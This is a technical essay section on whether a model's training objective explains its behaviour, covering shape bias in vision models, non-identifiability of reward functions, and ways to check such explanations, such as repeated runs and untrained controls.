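Shape preference is a good test of whether the objective matters, because researchers have used Geirhos and colleagues' conflict pictures on networks trained in many ways. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned generative text-to-image models into classifiers. For a diffusion model, they added noise to a picture, had the model remove it with the prompt "A bad photo of a cat", and repeated this for every other label. They took the label whose reconstruction was closest to the original as the model's answer. The diffusion model Imagen followed shape in 99% of cases and Stable Diffusion in 93%, compared with 96% for people and 21% for a ResNet-50 trained on labels.

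The objective might affect which cues a model learns. Suppose two cues always agree with the label. A classifier trained to predict the label can bring its loss close to zero using just one of them. A generative model has to predict the whole picture from the label, so it incurs an extra loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on every example if it gives the second cue's two values equal probability. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) proposes an explanation of this kind, and reports that generative classifiers consistently did better than ordinary ones on standard benchmarks with test data that differ from the training data.

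But learning both cues doesn't determine which one a model follows when they conflict. A generative model that gives each cue a 99% chance of matching the label would give both answers equal probability. The argument explains why Imagen would learn about shape, but not why it follows shape 99% of the time.

Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that their models also differ in data, architecture and training procedure. They suspected that the noise used in diffusion training mattered because it hides fine texture more than outlines. To test this, they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 to predict the labels of photographs with the same kind of noise added. Its shape preference rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when the test pictures were noisy too. Noise can therefore produce much of the effect without a generative objective, though training this network for 300 passes through the data, instead of the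 usual 90, may also have contributed.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared objectives on the same ImageNet photographs. One objective, SimCLR, uses no labels and trains a network to recognize when two cropped, blurred and recoloured pictures come from the same photograph. A ResNet-50 trained this way followed shape in 37.0% of cases, compared with 21.9% for one trained on labels. But a network trained on labels with the same alterations followed shape in 40.4% of cases, so the alterations could account for the whole gain.

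Training a network to identify how far a picture had been rotated raised shape preference from 21.9% to 32.3% for ResNet-50 and from 29.8% to 47.0% for AlexNet. All these networks received new final layers trained on ImageNet labels before the test, so the comparison is only between objectives for training the earlier layers.

The largest effect that Hermann and colleagues found came from the data. Cropping images less severely, adding colour changes, blur and noise, and training for longer raised a label-trained ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 62.2%. When Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time, they found that models for ordinary photographs relied most on shape, medical models emphasized colour, and models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

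Fine-tuning provides the cleanest evidence about image-text matching. According to *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), CLIP models kept their shape preference when fine-tuned on ImageNet with the matching objective, but lost some of it when fine-tuned to predict labels. Both used the same photographs, so the photographs alone can't explain the difference.

| Comparison | Shape preference | What changed besides the objective |
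|---|---|---|
| Labels to captions, largest ConvNeXt | 41.3% → 67.0% | Data |
| Labels to captions, largest ViT | 57.1% → 58.5% | Data |
| Labels (ResNet-50) to generation (Imagen) | 21% → 99% | Data, architecture and training procedure |
| Labels to SimCLR, ResNet-50 | 21.9% → 37.0% | Alterations to the pictures, length of training |
| Labels with SimCLR's alterations to SimCLR | 40.4% → 37.0% | Nothing intended |
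| Fine-tuning CLIP by matching or by labels | Kept or reduced | Nothing intended |

Even the wording of the test can change the result. In Jaini and colleagues' comparison, CLIP followed shape in 80% of cases with one prompt for each label and 57% with a combination of 80 prompts. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues moved the shape preference of a model that answers questions about pictures between 49% and 72% by changing its instructions. Comparing objectives therefore requires testing every model with the same question, put in the same way, which is hard when some models don't take text.

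### Different rewards, same behaviour

Someone who has only a finished agent can't retrain it with another objective, and generally can't identify its objective from its behaviour alone. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that more than one reward function generally fits an agent's behaviour, even if we know what the agent would do in every situation. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any agent, because it makes every possible behaviour optimal.

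Suppose an agent can choose between A and B and always chooses A. All the rewards in this table fit its behaviour, but they lead to different choices if A carries a larger penalty.

| Reward for A | Reward for B | Best choice | Best choice if A costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | B |
| 5 | 0 | A | A |
| 0 | −5 | A | A |
| 0 | 0 | Either | B |

Watching the agent choose A another thousand times wouldn't distinguish between the four rewards, because all of them are consistent with that choice. Changing the cost would rule out some of them, but infinitely many possible rewards would remain.

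Longer tasks add further possibilities. Let γ, a number below 1, be the factor by which the agent discounts each later reward. Pick any bounded function Φ of the state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from state s to state s′. The total added along a path is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Everything cancels except the term for the starting state, which the agent's actions don't affect. So the best behaviour stays the same, even though the reward for each move may look completely different. In 2023, Joar Skalse and colleagues worked out which rewards cannot be told apart from several kinds of data, including an agent's behaviour and human comparisons.

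We can learn more about an agent's rewards if it sometimes chooses B than if it always chooses A, but only when we know how it makes mistakes. Suppose it chooses A with probability σ((r(A) − r(B))/β). If it chooses A 73% of the time, r(A) exceeds r(B) by about 1 when β = 1 and by about 10 when β = 10.

All of this assumes the agent is pursuing the reward it was trained on, which may be false. When the coin was moved, the CoinRun agents acted as if they were rewarded for reaching the end of the level, but training had rewarded only collecting the coin. Someone who correctly identifies what an agent pursues can therefore still be wrong about its training objective.

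### Are implausible inputs good tests?

The argument for testing networks on noise, blank pictures and meaningless text is that training hardly constrained their answers to such inputs. All good classifiers give much the same answers on ordinary photographs, so those answers reveal little about how their inductive biases differ. Any regular pattern in a network's answers to white noise must come from something other than a correct answer in the training data. In "Deep Image Prior", for example, Ulyanov and colleagues fitted a network to pure noise as part of showing how strongly its architecture favours natural pictures.

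The argument against is that if nothing in training constrained the answer, it may be an accident. In Guo and colleagues' smallest network, the error beyond x = 2 came from a slope left over from the random initialisation. Ulyanov and colleagues raise a related problem in another experiment, which searched for pictures that produce given internal values in a trained network. They restricted the search to natural-looking pictures because the network's behaviour on other pictures is "in principle unspecified" and can lead the search anywhere.

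Training many networks with the same setup can show whether a behaviour comes from that setup or from chance. If 90 of 100 separately trained networks label the same noise "guitar", something in their shared setup favours that answer. If the networks give many different labels, any one network's answer is due to chance, though it still matters to anyone who uses that network. Neither result shows that the objective was responsible.

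To attribute a behaviour to the objective, one needs a theory that predicts how the model's answer should change with the loss. Kang and colleagues had such a theory, because the best constant answer depends on the loss. Without such a prediction, behaviour on implausible inputs is much better evidence about inductive bias than about the objective. Behaviour on inputs where familiar cues conflict is easier to interpret, because each possible answer at least corresponds to a cue that was useful in training.

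### Checking an explanation

Repeating the training is the most basic check, but a handful of runs may not be enough. If a behaviour appears in 30% of runs, there is a 17% chance that it won't appear in any of five runs (0.7⁵), but less than a 0.1% chance that it won't appear in any of 20. The repeats should also include pretraining where possible. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a large BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, and found that the models' reliance on gender stereotypes varied with the random seeds of both stages.

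An untrained control shows how much of a result needs no training at all, as it did for the Othello transformer's R-IB.

It also helps to state a prediction before running the experiment, because several explanations can usually be made to fit a known result. Jaini and colleagues' idea about noise passed such a test. A failed prediction can be just as useful. Hermann and colleagues tested whether convolution caused the preference for texture by comparing a ResNet-50 with a version that used attention instead. The attention network followed shape less often than the ordinary one (20.2% of cases versus 23.2%), which counts against that explanation.

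Finally, evidence from inside a model can confirm or correct what its behaviour suggests. AlexNet mostly classified images by texture, but Hermann and colleagues could decode shape from its convolutional layers with 77.9% accuracy and texture with only 65.6%. Those layers did represent shape, so an explanation of AlexNet's answers has to include what its later layers did with that information. For the 100 BERTs, the internal evidence agreed with the behaviour. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found the weights of models that used sentence structure and of those that relied on shared words in separate low-loss regions of the training loss landscape. The split in their behaviour was therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the test sentences.
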